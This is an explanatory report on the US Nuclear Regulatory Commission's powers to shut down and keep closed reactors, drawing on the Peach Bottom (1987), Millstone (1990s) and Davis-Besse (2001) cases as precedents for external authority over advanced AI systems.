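# Nuclear Regulatory Commission shutdown orders as a precedent for external authority to shut down AI

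## What can the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do to stop a reactor?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Up to five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, lead a professional staff of engineers, inspectors and lawyers. A company needs an NRC licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can order that company (the operator, or "licensee" in NRC documents) to shut the reactor down. The NRC can also decide when the reactor may restart.

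Governments now face the question of who outside a company should be able to shut down its advanced AI system if it is dangerous, and how sure of the danger they must be first. Nuclear regulators have dealt with similar questions for decades, with mixed results. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down. In the 1990s it kept the Millstone plant in Connecticut closed after its reactors had already stopped, and in late 2001 it drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse in Ohio but then dropped it. Something roughly similar happened with AI in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

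### What "off" means for a reactor

The core of a reactor is its fuel, in which atoms split and give off heat. Coolant (ordinary water, at all three of those plants) carries the heat away, and the plant uses that heat to make steam and generate electricity. The water circulates under high pressure inside a steel vessel and its pipes. If the water escapes and the back-up systems also fail, the core will probably melt and release radioactive material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study of Davis-Besse by the audit office of Congress.

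Operators can halt the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produces several per cent of full power just after shutdown, and the core needs cooling long afterwards. Engineers therefore distinguish hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the water is still hot and under pressure, from cold shutdown, in which the water has cooled below its ordinary boiling point. In cold shutdown, a leak is far less dangerous and workers can start opening equipment.

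Operators routinely put a reactor into cold shutdown every eighteen months to two years for a refuelling outage. They replace part of the fuel and inspect equipment that nobody can reach while the reactor runs. Between outages the plant sells electricity around the clock, and an unplanned stop costs its owner that income. A safety dispute can easily become a dispute about whether an inspection can wait for the next outage, as happened at Davis-Besse.

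### Reasonable assurance

The NRC's authority to shut down reactors comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to GAO, under that Act and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the NRC writes the rules, licenses and inspects plants, and requires action when necessary to protect public safety. Operators are primarily responsible for running their plants safely.

William Travers (2001), the head of the NRC's staff, sent the commissioners the draft shutdown order for Davis-Besse in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. The draft relied on six provisions of the Act: sections 103, 161b, 161i, 161o, 182 and 187. These cover licences for commercial reactors, the power to set safety requirements by rule or by order, the power to demand records and inspect, the information an operator must supply, and changes to existing licences.

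Throughout, the NRC applies the standard of reasonable assurance of adequate protection, which means justified confidence, short of certainty, that the public is safe enough. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the NRC to find, before it grants an operating licence, that the final design gives reasonable assurance that running the plant will not endanger public health and safety. The rules on emergency planning also use the phrase "reasonable assurance", which has no numerical threshold.

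In the Davis-Besse draft, the official who was to sign wrote that he lacked reasonable assurance that protection would continue without timely inspections. He did not claim that the reactor was about to fail. Under this standard, an operator must keep the NRC's confidence for as long as the reactor runs, and the NRC can lose that confidence over a serious, well-founded doubt, without proof of imminent failure.

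The NRC's regulation on orders lets it act on violations or on "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts", so it can stop a plant that obeys every rule. GAO described a narrower power, to shut a plant that is both failing to meet its licence conditions and posing an undue risk, but the regulation is the better guide to what the agency may do. The NRC normally presumes that compliance with its regulations gives adequate protection. Its staff argued in 2001 that a "special circumstance" could rebut this presumption, in that case because the required inspections could not reliably detect the kind of cracking they feared. In their draft, they also argued that Davis-Besse was very probably in breach of its licence already, perhaps because a shutdown order looks safer when it rests on a violation as well as a hazard.

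### From a letter to a revoked licence

The NRC's mildest option is to request information. Under § 50.54(f) of its regulations, set out in the eCFR, every power reactor's operating licence requires the operator to answer such requests with written statements under oath, so that the NRC can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC must first justify the burden of the request in writing, unless it is only checking compliance with the existing licence. If NRC staff prepare the justification, their executive director or a delegate must approve it. Plants licensed under the newer Part 53 rules have the same duty to respond, under the eCFR's *§ 53.1580 Information requests*.

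When the NRC questions an operator about a reactor's safety, the operator must make a sworn case for continuing to run it. The question cannot itself stop the reactor, but it gives the NRC much more leverage once the reactor has stopped for some other reason. In a press release about Millstone, NRC (1996) described letters that required the operator to supply information on the plants' safety before any restart. Because the reactors were already shut down, the operator could not resume selling their electricity without answering.

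The NRC's next option is a confirmatory action letter, which records what an operator has promised to do, often including staying shut until the NRC agrees to a restart. The letter does not create a legal duty in the way an order does, and its force comes mostly from the order that the NRC may issue if the operator breaks its promise. A letter is faster because the NRC need not prove a violation or offer a hearing, but the operator has to agree to it.

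A confirmatory order makes agreed commitments binding. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, as in force in July 2026, sets the procedure for this and every other order. An operator that consents in writing gives up its right to a hearing and to any review by the commissioners or a court of what it agreed to. The order then binds as firmly as one made after a full hearing. At Millstone in August 1996, the operator agreed to hire independent engineers to check its repairs, and the NRC made that promise binding through a confirmatory order. The NRC let anyone else whom the order adversely affected request a hearing, but not the operator.

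The Millstone order was both confirmatory, meaning that the operator agreed to it, and immediately effective, meaning that it was binding as soon as the NRC issued it. Ordinarily the recipient can challenge an order before its terms take effect, as the NRC explained in the Federal Register (2015), but an immediately effective order stays in force during the challenge. The NRC may issue one only if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation or the conduct behind it was wilful, and it must give its reasons.

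An operator contesting such an order must file an answer under oath within 20 days, unless the order sets another period. The answer must admit or deny each allegation, and the operator may demand a hearing. With the answer or before it, the operator may also file a separate motion challenging only the order's immediate effect, supported by affidavits or other evidence. The motion must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. The NRC staff have five days to respond. The presiding officer, who hears the case inside the NRC, may take live testimony on this motion but may not allow subpoenas or discovery.

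An operator challenging an order must first produce evidence against it. The Commission's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the grounds for the order and the need for it to take effect immediately. That standard is well short of proof that an accident is coming, which suits a regulator that has to act before accidents happen.

The procedure heavily favours the NRC while the operator's motion against immediate effect is pending. Under § 2.202 the presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the motion, or at any other time. If the officer upholds the immediate effect, that is the agency's final action on the point, and the operator can go to court. If the officer rules for the operator, the ruling goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act, so the reactor can stay closed even after the operator wins its motion.

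When the NRC proposed this procedure, it argued that a hearing "conducted on an accelerated basis" struck the proper balance between private and governmental interests. That gives little protection to a company losing money every day, because the regulation requires the presiding officer to decide "expeditiously" but sets no deadline. It also allows the hearing to be delayed for good cause, within the limits of due process.

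Cost also constrains the NRC through its "backfit" rule. Unless the operator consents, the rule applies when an order changes a reactor's licence by imposing a new requirement on an existing plant. The agency must then normally show that the gain in safety justifies the expense. However, the rule exempts measures required for adequate protection, and a shutdown order based on a lack of reasonable assurance is meant to fall under that exemption.

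The NRC's strongest instrument is revoking the licence. *Modification and Revocation of Licenses*, the NRC's rule for licences to hold nuclear material, lists grounds that include material false statements and the discovery of conditions that would have led the NRC to refuse the licence. The Atomic Energy Act applies the same grounds to reactors. But revocation is an awkward way to make a reactor safe, because the hot fuel remains on site and someone with legal duties has to look after it. Even when a reactor closes permanently, its licence continues until the NRC ends it, so that the owner remains bound to keep the site safe.

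The NRC can order a shutdown by modifying a reactor's licence. The draft order for Davis-Besse would have added three conditions: shut down by 31 December 2001 and go to cold shutdown, show by inspection that certain parts had no significant defects, and stay shut down until the NRC's staff accepted the results. The last condition, restart approval, arguably matters as much as the first, because without it an operator could comply by shutting down briefly and then restarting.

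Some of this law may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that in September the NRC proposed broadly revising its licensing and oversight rules for both existing plants and new applicants. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that in October the agency also finalised faster schedules for contested hearings, but these apply to licence applications, not to an operator's challenge to a shutdown order.

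### Limits that need no order

Most of what keeps a reactor within its limits doesn't involve an order. Every operating licence contains technical specifications, which are limits the applicant proposes based on its own safety analysis. The NRC may add others. Some of these specifications require the operator to shut the reactor down without waiting to be told.

The strictest specifications are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers around radioactive material. Under § 50.36 in the eCFR, an operator that exceeds one must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC, investigate the cause, and stay shut down until the NRC authorises a restart. Limiting conditions for operation set minimum performance levels for safety equipment. An operator that falls below them must shut down or take remedial steps permitted by the specifications, but § 50.36 does not require it to get the NRC's permission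 before restarting.

Other licence conditions work in a similar way. Plants under the NRC's newer earthquake criteria must shut down after strong enough shaking. Before restarting, the operator must show the NRC that nothing essential was damaged. The process for poor emergency planning is slower and more negotiable. If the NRC finds that the plans do not give reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and the operator does not correct the faults within four months, the commissioners decide whether to shut down the plant. The operator may argue that the faults are minor or that it has compelling reasons to keep running.

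An automatic limit has a great advantage over an order, because the two sides agree on the threshold in advance, when no particular shutdown is at stake. But it works only if somebody knows that the reactor has crossed the threshold. The Davis-Besse licence prohibited operation with any leak through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds the coolant in. Travers's staff thought it "highly probable" that such a leak existed, but nobody had confirmed one, and the reactor kept running.

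### Who decides

The regulations give nearly all these powers to "the Commission", which often means a senior member of staff rather than the five commissioners. The Davis-Besse draft had a signature line for Samuel Collins, director of the office that oversees reactors. Travers sent it to the commissioners "for information", without asking for their approval, and noted that the staff would wait at least five working days before issuing it. The staff would also have decided on restart, and Collins could have relaxed or withdrawn any of the conditions if the operator showed good cause.

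At Millstone the commissioners kept the restart decision. Dividing the work this way makes some sense, because a stop may be urgent and a restart rarely is, and a vote by presidential appointees gives a contested reopening more authority than a director's letter could. But the two cases also show that the division is a choice, and § 2.202 does not reserve restarts for the commissioners.

The staff had a good deal of discretion over when to shut down a plant. The NRC had detailed rules on how to issue an order and how an operator could contest it. But when GAO examined the Davis-Besse decision in 2004, it found that the agency had no written guidance on when to order a shutdown, and that the staff had used guidance meant for operators' requests to amend their licences. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance on shutdowns, but the NRC disagreed.

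NRC staff learn much of what they know about a plant from resident inspectors, agency employees who work at the site and assess its physical condition and the operator's quality checks. The NRC's Inspector General, an office within the agency, investigates the agency's conduct and published reports on Davis-Besse in 2002 and 2003. GAO, which works for Congress, examines the NRC from outside. For its 2004 study, it read the NRC's internal emails, briefing slides and draft order, and had three academic engineers review the risk calculations. Neither body can shut down or reopen a reactor, and both usually begin their reviews after the NRC has made its decision.

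## Why did the NRC order Peach Bottom shut in 1987?

The NRC ordered the shutdown because control room operators at the plant were sleeping on duty and their managers had not stopped them. Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom's two reactors, Units 2 and 3, and each control room operator held a personal NRC licence. On 24 March 1987 a confidential source told the NRC about the sleeping. A week later the agency ordered the company to shut down Unit 3, the only reactor running, and neither unit ran again for more than two years.

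### From the tip to the order

The NRC's regional office first kept inspectors in the control room almost continuously, starting on 25 March, while it checked what it had been told. The rota in *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) covered all three daily shifts. By 26 March, NRC staff had also heard that people on duty were reading unrelated material, that every level of the shift was involved, and that managers knew, according to *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987), a file of NRC memos and briefing slides.

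The company also heard this on 26 March, when someone told its vice president for nuclear operations, without giving names or times, that control room staff had been seen apparently asleep. The next day he ordered managers by memo to suspend anyone who appeared to be sleeping at their post and to recommend their dismissal. Plant management circulated the memo to every licensed operator, so the inspectors in the control room were unlikely to catch anyone after that.

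From Friday 27 March through the weekend, an investigator from the NRC's Office of Investigations, which looks into suspected wrongdoing, questioned witnesses about what had happened on earlier nights. Victor Stello, the head of the NRC's staff, credited those interviews with establishing an immediate safety concern and making the order possible (*OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, 1987).

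Gallo's slides describe several incidents in which staff were asleep or distracted on duty. Once, all three control room operators were asleep while their supervisor read a magazine. Another time, the shift superintendent (the most senior person on duty), the supervisor and two operators were asleep, and the third operator was in a different room. A superintendent once slept for an hour and a half. On another occasion, the operators all gathered round a computer to play a game.

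NRC staff delivered the order by hand at 11:30 a.m. on Tuesday 31 March. It gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3, but the company began reducing power ten minutes later and had the reactor cold by midnight. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The order required both units to stay cold, and the company had seven days to explain how it would follow the rules while the reactors were shut. Before proposing to restart either reactor, the company had to submit a detailed plan for the NRC's regional administrator to approve.

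### The findings and the reasoning

The NRC found in its order that control room staff had periodically slept or been "otherwise inattentive" for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. It also found that their shift supervisors and superintendents, and the plant managers above them, either knew and condoned this or should have known and corrected it. The agency repeated these findings to all other nuclear operators in its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

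With the words "should have known," the NRC did not have to prove what each manager knew. Managers who knew about the sleeping had tolerated it and those who didn't had failed to supervise, so either way the NRC could not count on the company to fix the problem.

*Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018), a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives Stello's central argument. Stello wrote that the company should have known from past enforcement and the investigation so far that its operations staff would not or could not follow NRC requirements, and that it had failed to correct this. He therefore lacked reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

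The last step is the boldest, because it goes from a lack of confidence to an immediate threat without any estimate of how likely an accident had become. No equipment had failed. The company's chief executive told employees on 3 April that the problem was some people's attitudes, not the condition of the plant or the company's technical expertise.

The NRC ordered the shutdown because it considered a reactor's safety to depend partly on people who are awake and ready to respond when conditions change. Thomas Murley, by then director of its reactor office, explained this reasoning to Maryland's members of Congress in testimony in February 1988. The agency released the testimony together with Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, a memo by one of its lawyers. Murley said that the plant's management and its independent quality assurance programme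 had both failed to find and resolve the problem with the control room staff.

### Why this evidence was enough

Gallo's slides list four "key points of decision": the conduct was pervasive and long-standing, the NRC had extensive corroboration, and management was aware but had not been able to correct it. Several witnesses described whole shifts asleep, including superintendents. This was evidence of a problem with the company, whereas a single sleeping operator would have been a disciplinary matter.

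Investigators could also check the facts in days rather than months, without opening any equipment or modeling how a part might fail. The company could not easily commission a rival analysis, since everyone understands why three people asleep in a control room is a problem. Sleeping on duty already violated NRC requirements, so the agency did not have to create a new standard.

By 31 March inspectors were in the control room day and night, and the company had threatened to dismiss anyone who dozed. The risk that all the operators would be asleep that evening was probably lower than it had been for months, so it is reasonable to object to the word "immediate". But the NRC could not keep staff in the room indefinitely. The order was mainly about the managers who would still be in charge once the inspectors left, and a week of good behaviour proved very little about them.

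With a standard based on confidence, though, the regulator must later decide whether people's attitudes have changed or whether they have learned to look as if they have. This problem showed up within a week. On 7 April the plant's operations superintendent wrote to control room staff that the NRC saw them as discourteous and careless about safety. He asked them to keep their feet off the control panels, and said that whether they agreed with the NRC was "unimportant" because they had to convince it of their commitment.

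### What the NRC had missed

The sleeping had gone on for at least five months at a plant that the NRC already considered badly run. Gallo listed 29 earlier enforcement steps between April 1981 and February 1987, including letters, conferences, an order and six fines totaling $485,000. GAO later compared the plant with others and found that it ranked poorly on NRC evaluations.

One warning came on a night shift in June 1985, when an NRC inspector saw a Unit 3 operator at the control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to trick the inspector into thinking he was. The NRC met with the company and asked it to prevent a recurrence, but took no enforcement action. In June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000 after four licensed staff made a series of errors during a startup. Its regular assessment, issued the same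 month, criticised weak management and a complacent attitude to procedures.

The NRC had correctly identified the problem nine months before the order, but it was less successful at finding the conduct that would prove it. Its general complaints about complacency had led to improvement plans and meetings with senior executives, while night-shift staff kept sleeping on duty. GAO reported in 1987 that the agency had no guidelines on when safety or management problems justified a shutdown, and that the commissioners could not agree on the specifics.

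In the NRC's defence, the long record helped to justify the order. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulates the company's electricity prices, quoted the order's statement that enforcement history on procedures and attention to duty "has been poor". Without those years of failed corrections, the company could have argued more plausibly that it deserved a chance to discipline the staff who had slept on duty itself. But the same record shows that the company had already had many chances to correct its problems.

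### Where the tip came from

The NRC kept its source confidential, but a letter from Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), identified the whistleblowers as six General Electric engineers. Nuclear companies fund INPO to evaluate their plants, and it had warned about Peach Bottom since 1984. Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). According to Pate, the company had hired the engineers in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make them more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, without result, and then "blew the whistle" to the NRC.

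The tip therefore came from outside only in a limited sense. These engineers were not company employees, but they were in the control room at night, when NRC inspectors seldom were. They arrived at roughly the start of the five months in the order. The sleeping may well have started much earlier, when nobody present was willing to report it.

Employees had some reason to stay quiet. In February 1987, six weeks before the tip, the NRC had fined the company $50,000 for firing an employee who engaged in legally protected activity, which includes raising safety concerns. Contractors from another firm were perhaps less exposed to retaliation.

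A second case at Peach Bottom shows that a tip is useful only if the regulator checks it properly. Lochbaum recounted that in March 2007, under a different owner, the NRC received allegations that security guards at the plant were sleeping and that managers knew. This time the agency wrote to the owner a month later to ask whether the allegations were true. The owner replied that the guards were attentive, and NRC inspectors reached the same conclusion in August. In September a New York television station broadcast videos of guards asleep that June and August. The NRC issued a low-level finding against the owner, with no fine and no shutdown. The milder penalty is defensible because the guards were waiting in a ready room, not running a reactor. The NRC's handling of the tip is harder to defend, because it let the company whose managers stood accused investigate first.

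### The allegation against an inspector

In May 1987 a company lawyer telephoned Gutierrez with two allegations about the NRC inspectors watching the control room. The lawyer said that an operator reportedly had to wake an inspector twice in one night, and that a radiation worker had seen inspectors chatting with operators who were away from their panels.

The NRC's Office of Inspector and Auditor, its internal investigations unit, opened an inquiry the next day. The operator said that early on 30 March he had twice started a conversation with the inspector after seeing his eyes close, but he could not say whether the inspector was asleep. A shift supervisor said both inspectors on duty had trouble staying awake and had short periods of "inattentiveness". The inspector agreed that he had become very tired but firmly denied sleeping. He said he had left the room to revive himself, as his instructions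 allowed. Computer records of the control room doors showed at least one inspector inside all night, except for 27 minutes at about the time the two went to eat.

The inquiry, conducted by an office within the NRC, found the claim that the inspector had slept unsubstantiated, although he had been "in danger of inadvertently falling asleep". It also found the complaint about distraction unsubstantiated, because the worker could give no dates or names. Both conclusions seem fair. But the order had condemned company staff for being "otherwise inattentive" as well as asleep, and the NRC was more forgiving of drowsiness in its own employee, though he was not operating a reactor.

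### Getting a plan that the NRC would accept

The company immediately put monitors in the control room around the clock, replaced the operations engineer and changed the chairs. Its chief executive guessed that the plant would need months to return to service.

Philadelphia Electric Company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987, and the agency put its review on hold in October. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explained that the plan did not address the company's inability to find and correct its own problems or show how the proposed changes would address the causes. In the next version, the company identified nine issues in the shutdown order and linked each to a cause and a set of corrective actions. The four causes were poor leadership at the plant, a failure to train replacement operators in time, a culture left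 over from coal and oil plants and from the years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and senior executives' failure to recognise how serious the problems were.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety organization, thought that Philadelphia Electric's executives were blaming the control room operators. Its president, Zack Pate, called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and wrote that operators had reason to see themselves as scapegoats, since no one at corporate level seemed to have faced consequences. INPO had evaluated the plant again in September 1987, six months into the shutdown, and put it in the lowest category. INPO could not close a reactor, but it could put pressure on the company, and Pate asked the company to send his letter to its co-owners, its nuclear insurer and the NRC.

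Although some of Pate's advice called for more oversight, he also argued that the company was adding so many monitors and review groups that it would undermine the managers who were meant to be accountable. He suggested that the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators' behaviour worse by provoking resentment. This argument has some merit, but people outside the plant learned of the behaviour only because of those engineers.

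In March 1988 the chief executive and the president retired, and their successor submitted a revised plan in April. When a senator asked what the NRC would require before a restart, its chairman, Lando Zech (1988), answered in May that the company's plan would become the restart criteria once the agency accepted it. The NRC had not yet found any version wholly satisfactory. The review had also expanded well beyond operators sleeping on duty to include maintenance. The plant had about 11,200 open maintenance items, some 3,200 of them on safety-related equipment, and the company planned to finish the safety-related work before asking to restart.

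NRC staff accepted the plan in October 1988, nineteen months after the order. This approach let the agency fit its demands to the plant, but it gave the company no fixed target and outsiders no independent standard for judging whether the NRC was too strict or too lenient.

### Penalties

In August 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. It also fined 33 present or former control room operators between $500 and $1,000 each. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, the agency had never fined individual operators before. Three of the newest staff received violation notices without a fine.

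The NRC considered revoking the operators' licences and decided against it. The shift superintendents had already lost theirs, because the company had removed them from licensed duties. NRC staff reasoned that the other operators had completed retraining and had mostly admitted fault, that managers bore much of the blame, and that the plant was safer with experienced people.

The fines were small compared with the cost of the shutdown. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the total cost to the company at about $250 million, including plant modifications and replacement electricity, so the corporate fine was about 0.5% of the total. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission required the company to justify passing any of these costs on to customers, and the company said it would not seek to recover replacement power costs caused solely by the NRC's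 order.

### The restart vote and the missing criteria

By early 1989 the company had replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, and about half of the new ones came from outside. Commissioner James Curtiss visited on 27 March. Notes of his visit, filed with Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, record that NRC inspectors saw no significant obstacle to restart but thought attitudes would take longer to change. Curtiss worried that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months, which was barely long enough to get both reactors running.

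The commissioners voted 3 to 0 on 17 April 1989 to let the plant restart. Curtiss was abroad and missed the vote. Another commissioner, Kenneth Rogers, abstained because he had once served on the company's board. Of the 39 control room operators then at the plant, 24 had been there when the NRC shut it down. The company still had to complete a list of technical items before reaching full power, with NRC inspectors watching. According to Lochbaum, Unit 2 restarted in May and Unit 3 in December.

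GAO published its review of the process two and a half weeks after the vote and considered the NRC's actions reasonable. The NRC had approved a corrective plan, carried out several inspections, obtained independent reviews and, with the company, held nine meetings for public comment. But GAO found that no criteria had required any of these steps. The next plant might get a much less thorough review, and its owner could not know in advance what the NRC expected. That August, an NRC official said the special panel that oversaw the restart had been effective but took a lot of staff time. The demand on staff gave the agency a reason to review restarts less thoroughly when it was busy.

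GAO recommended that restart criteria include at least approval of the operator's plan, inspections to confirm that the operator had carried it out, independent review of the NRC's own work, and public participation. In March 1990, the NRC adopted restart guidelines that included all four. It also began allowing inspectors to visit plants without advance notice, a change GAO attributed to the Peach Bottom shutdown.

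## Who shut the Millstone reactors, and how did the NRC keep them shut?

The company that ran Millstone shut down all three reactors itself between November 1995 and March 1996. The NRC never ordered any of them to shut down, though accounts of the case often credit it with doing so. The Center for Land Use Interpretation, for example, wrote in *Millstone Nuclear Power Plant, Connecticut* that the agency ordered Unit 1 shut in 1995. The NRC's two orders, in August and October 1996, set conditions for restarting the reactors. Unit 3 stayed shut for more than two years, Unit 2 stayed shut for more than three, and Unit 1 never restarted.

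### How each reactor stopped

Millstone's operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, shut down Unit 1 on 4 November 1995 for a refuelling outage it expected to last 50 days. In August 1995, George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, had petitioned the NRC to close the reactor. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*, he alleged that for 20 years Northeast had moved all 580 of the reactor's fuel assemblies into a storage pool during outages, although it had authority to keep only a third as many there.

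The NRC let the outage go ahead. Time's *Nuclear Warriors* reported that the agency rejected Galatis's challenge to a licence amendment as outside the scope of its rules, then granted the amendment, and that Northeast began moving fuel the next morning. In December the NRC's Inspector General found that the company had unloaded fuel improperly for 20 years. NRC inspectors and headquarters staff had known about the practice without recognising it as a violation. On 13 December, when Unit 1 had already been down for more than five weeks, the NRC sent Northeast a § 50.54(f) letter requiring it to explain before any restart how it would keep the reactor within its licence.

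Northeast shut down Unit 2 on 20 February 1996 because debris could clog valves in the emergency system that injects water into the core after a leak. The system had two duplicate sets of equipment, meant to back each other up, but both had the same weakness. The NRC had put all three reactors on its watch list in January, but it sent its letter setting conditions for Unit 2's restart on 7 March, after the shutdown.

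The NRC came closest to causing a shutdown at Unit 3. In late February, Northeast reported internally that its managers kept failing to correct errors in Unit 1's safety documents, and that its other reactors might have the same problem. On 7 March, with Unit 3 at full power, the NRC gave the company 30 days to explain what this meant for that reactor, and then began a special inspection. Northeast shut down Unit 3 on 30 March after finding that valves serving an emergency pump did not meet NRC requirements. The fault had existed since the reactor first operated more than ten years earlier.

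The inspection may well have made Northeast look harder, but the NRC credited the company with finding the fault. The letter restricting Unit 3's restart followed on 4 April. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson (1996), sent this chronology to members of Congress with the August order.

### How a stop became a lock

The NRC's watch list named plants whose weaknesses called for extra attention. In *Millstone Restart Review Process*, James Taylor (1997), then head of the NRC's staff, explained the list's categories to the commissioners. Category 2 plants could run under close NRC watch. Category 3 plants had to stay shut until the operator had set up and carried out adequate improvement programmes, and only the commissioners could let them restart. In June 1996 the NRC moved all three Millstone reactors from Category 2 to Category 3. They were then the only reactors in the country at that level,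 according to minutes published with the first report of the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), which Connecticut's legislature had created.

Northeast did not contest this. On 13 August it agreed in writing not to start a chain reaction in any of the reactors until the Commission approved. The numbered terms of the next day's order did not repeat that promise, but they had much the same effect because they required outside experts to verify the repairs at each unit, "to the satisfaction of the NRC", before the unit restarted.

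The power to block a restart is separate from the power to order a shutdown, and it is much easier to use. If the operator contests an order to shut down a running reactor, the order has to be upheld at a hearing. At Millstone, the NRC only had to withhold its consent, and the company had to show that its plants were safe.

The weakness of this power is that something else has to stop the reactor first. Unit 3 had run for a decade with the faulty valves. At Haddam Neck, another Connecticut plant in the same corporate group, the technical specifications required a shutdown in July 1996 when a cooling system proved inoperable. The owners later decided to dismantle the plant.

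The NRC used the guidelines it had adopted after Peach Bottom for the restart reviews. Even so, Northeast had no fixed set of requirements at the start, because a panel of NRC staff kept a plan for each reactor and could add to it as new problems appeared. Unit 3's list grew to 83 significant items, and Northeast submitted 216 packages of evidence to close them.

### Who checked the repairs?

A reactor's licence is based on a safety analysis that describes its equipment and how that equipment would behave in an accident. At Millstone, the analysis, the procedures and the hardware no longer matched. At Units 2 and 3, Northeast had installed instruments without removing their plastic shipping plugs. At Unit 2, an undocumented change had extended a pipe through an opening under a wall to the outside, where it froze and disabled both trains of a cooling-water system. By July 1996 the company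 had counted 1,187 discrepancies at Unit 3 and planned to correct 597 of them before restart.

Northeast had its own programme to find and fix these faults. William Russell, director of the NRC's reactor office, concluded that the programme was not enough, because the company had known of weaknesses in its internal oversight since 1991 and had not corrected them. He issued the August order for independent verification two days after NRC staff met the company about it. In his covering letter, he acknowledged signs of weakness in the NRC's own oversight of the plant.

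Northeast chose and paid the outside experts, and the NRC had to approve both the team and its plan of work. For Unit 3 the company picked Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm. Local residents objected that a firm chosen and paid by Northeast, and dependent on the nuclear industry for much of its income, might be biased. The NRC's answer was a set of rules, which Joseph Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, described after succeeding Taylor:

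- The firm could not own Northeast's stock or bonds. NRC staff interviewed each specialist about financial interests and previous work on Unit 3.
- The firm could not seek new work at any Northeast Utilities plant during the contract or for 12 months afterwards.
- It reported its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, and posted them online two business days later.
- The NRC monitored all but administrative contact between the firm and the company, most of it had to be in writing, and the state's advisory council could observe.

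These rules dealt well with the firm's ties to Northeast, but less well with its ties to the industry, since Sargent & Lundy still had reason to stay on good terms with other nuclear operators. Taylor had conceded that it was hard to find a competent firm with no previous involvement with the company. Callan found that the rules also made technical exchanges slow and inefficient, because engineers had to write to each other about questions they could have settled by telephone. The NRC gave the firm final approval only in August 1997, a year after the order.

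### What the sample could show

Northeast reviewed all 88 of Unit 3's safety-related or risk-significant systems, which took about 700,000 hours of work. Sargent & Lundy then spent about 160,000 hours testing whether that review was thorough. The firm examined 15 of the 88 systems in depth, back to the original licence, and checked how they connected to 51 others. It also checked the critical features of the 22 systems needed to limit accidents, and about 300 past changes to the plant.

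The NRC selected the 15 systems but let Connecticut's council choose two groups that accounted for 11 of them, partly to reassure residents who feared that Northeast would learn the list early and prepare those systems specially. At Unit 2, the council announced its choices three days after Northeast declared that it had finished its own search for problems.

The NRC graded findings on four levels. Level 1 meant that a safety system could not do its job, Level 2 that one of two redundant trains would fail, Level 3 that a system departed from its design or licence but would still work, and Level 4 that there was a minor error. By late May 1998 the firm had reported no findings at Level 1 or 2, 18 at Level 3 and 580 at Level 4. The NRC concluded that Northeast's review had been effective and did not enlarge the sample. Callan accepted that similar faults probably remained in systems nobody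 had rechecked, but expected them to be minor too.

That inference is reasonable, but weaker than the hours of work might suggest. If five of the 88 systems had serious faults, a random sample of 15 would have missed all five about 38% of the time. The actual chance of finding one was higher, because the sample favoured riskier systems and the other checks covered systems outside it. The NRC also spent about 12,000 hours on its own inspections, including one of a system outside the firm's sample. When its inspectors raised the possibility that trapped air might disable emergency pumps, Northeast reviewed about 25 systems in response. It later satisfied the NRC that the pumps would have worked. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council still questioned the company's work on systems outside the sample.

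Unit 2 did worse than Unit 3. Northeast hired Parsons Power Group, which examined 11 of Unit 2's 63 systems. Travers (1998) told the commissioners in *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* that Parsons and the company had confirmed 59 Level 3 findings by November 1998. That is more than five per system examined, compared with about one at Unit 3. None of the findings closed by then was Level 1 or 2.

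### Workers who reported hazards

Other Millstone employees had gone to the NRC before Galatis. In 1996 Time reported that two dozen had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. One of them, Paul Blanch, had discovered that some of Unit 3's safety instruments did not work properly, and was then harassed across the company. In May 1993 the NRC fined Northeast $100,000 for discrimination. A vice president had taken part in it, and more senior executives, including the chief executive, had known about it and failed to act effectively.

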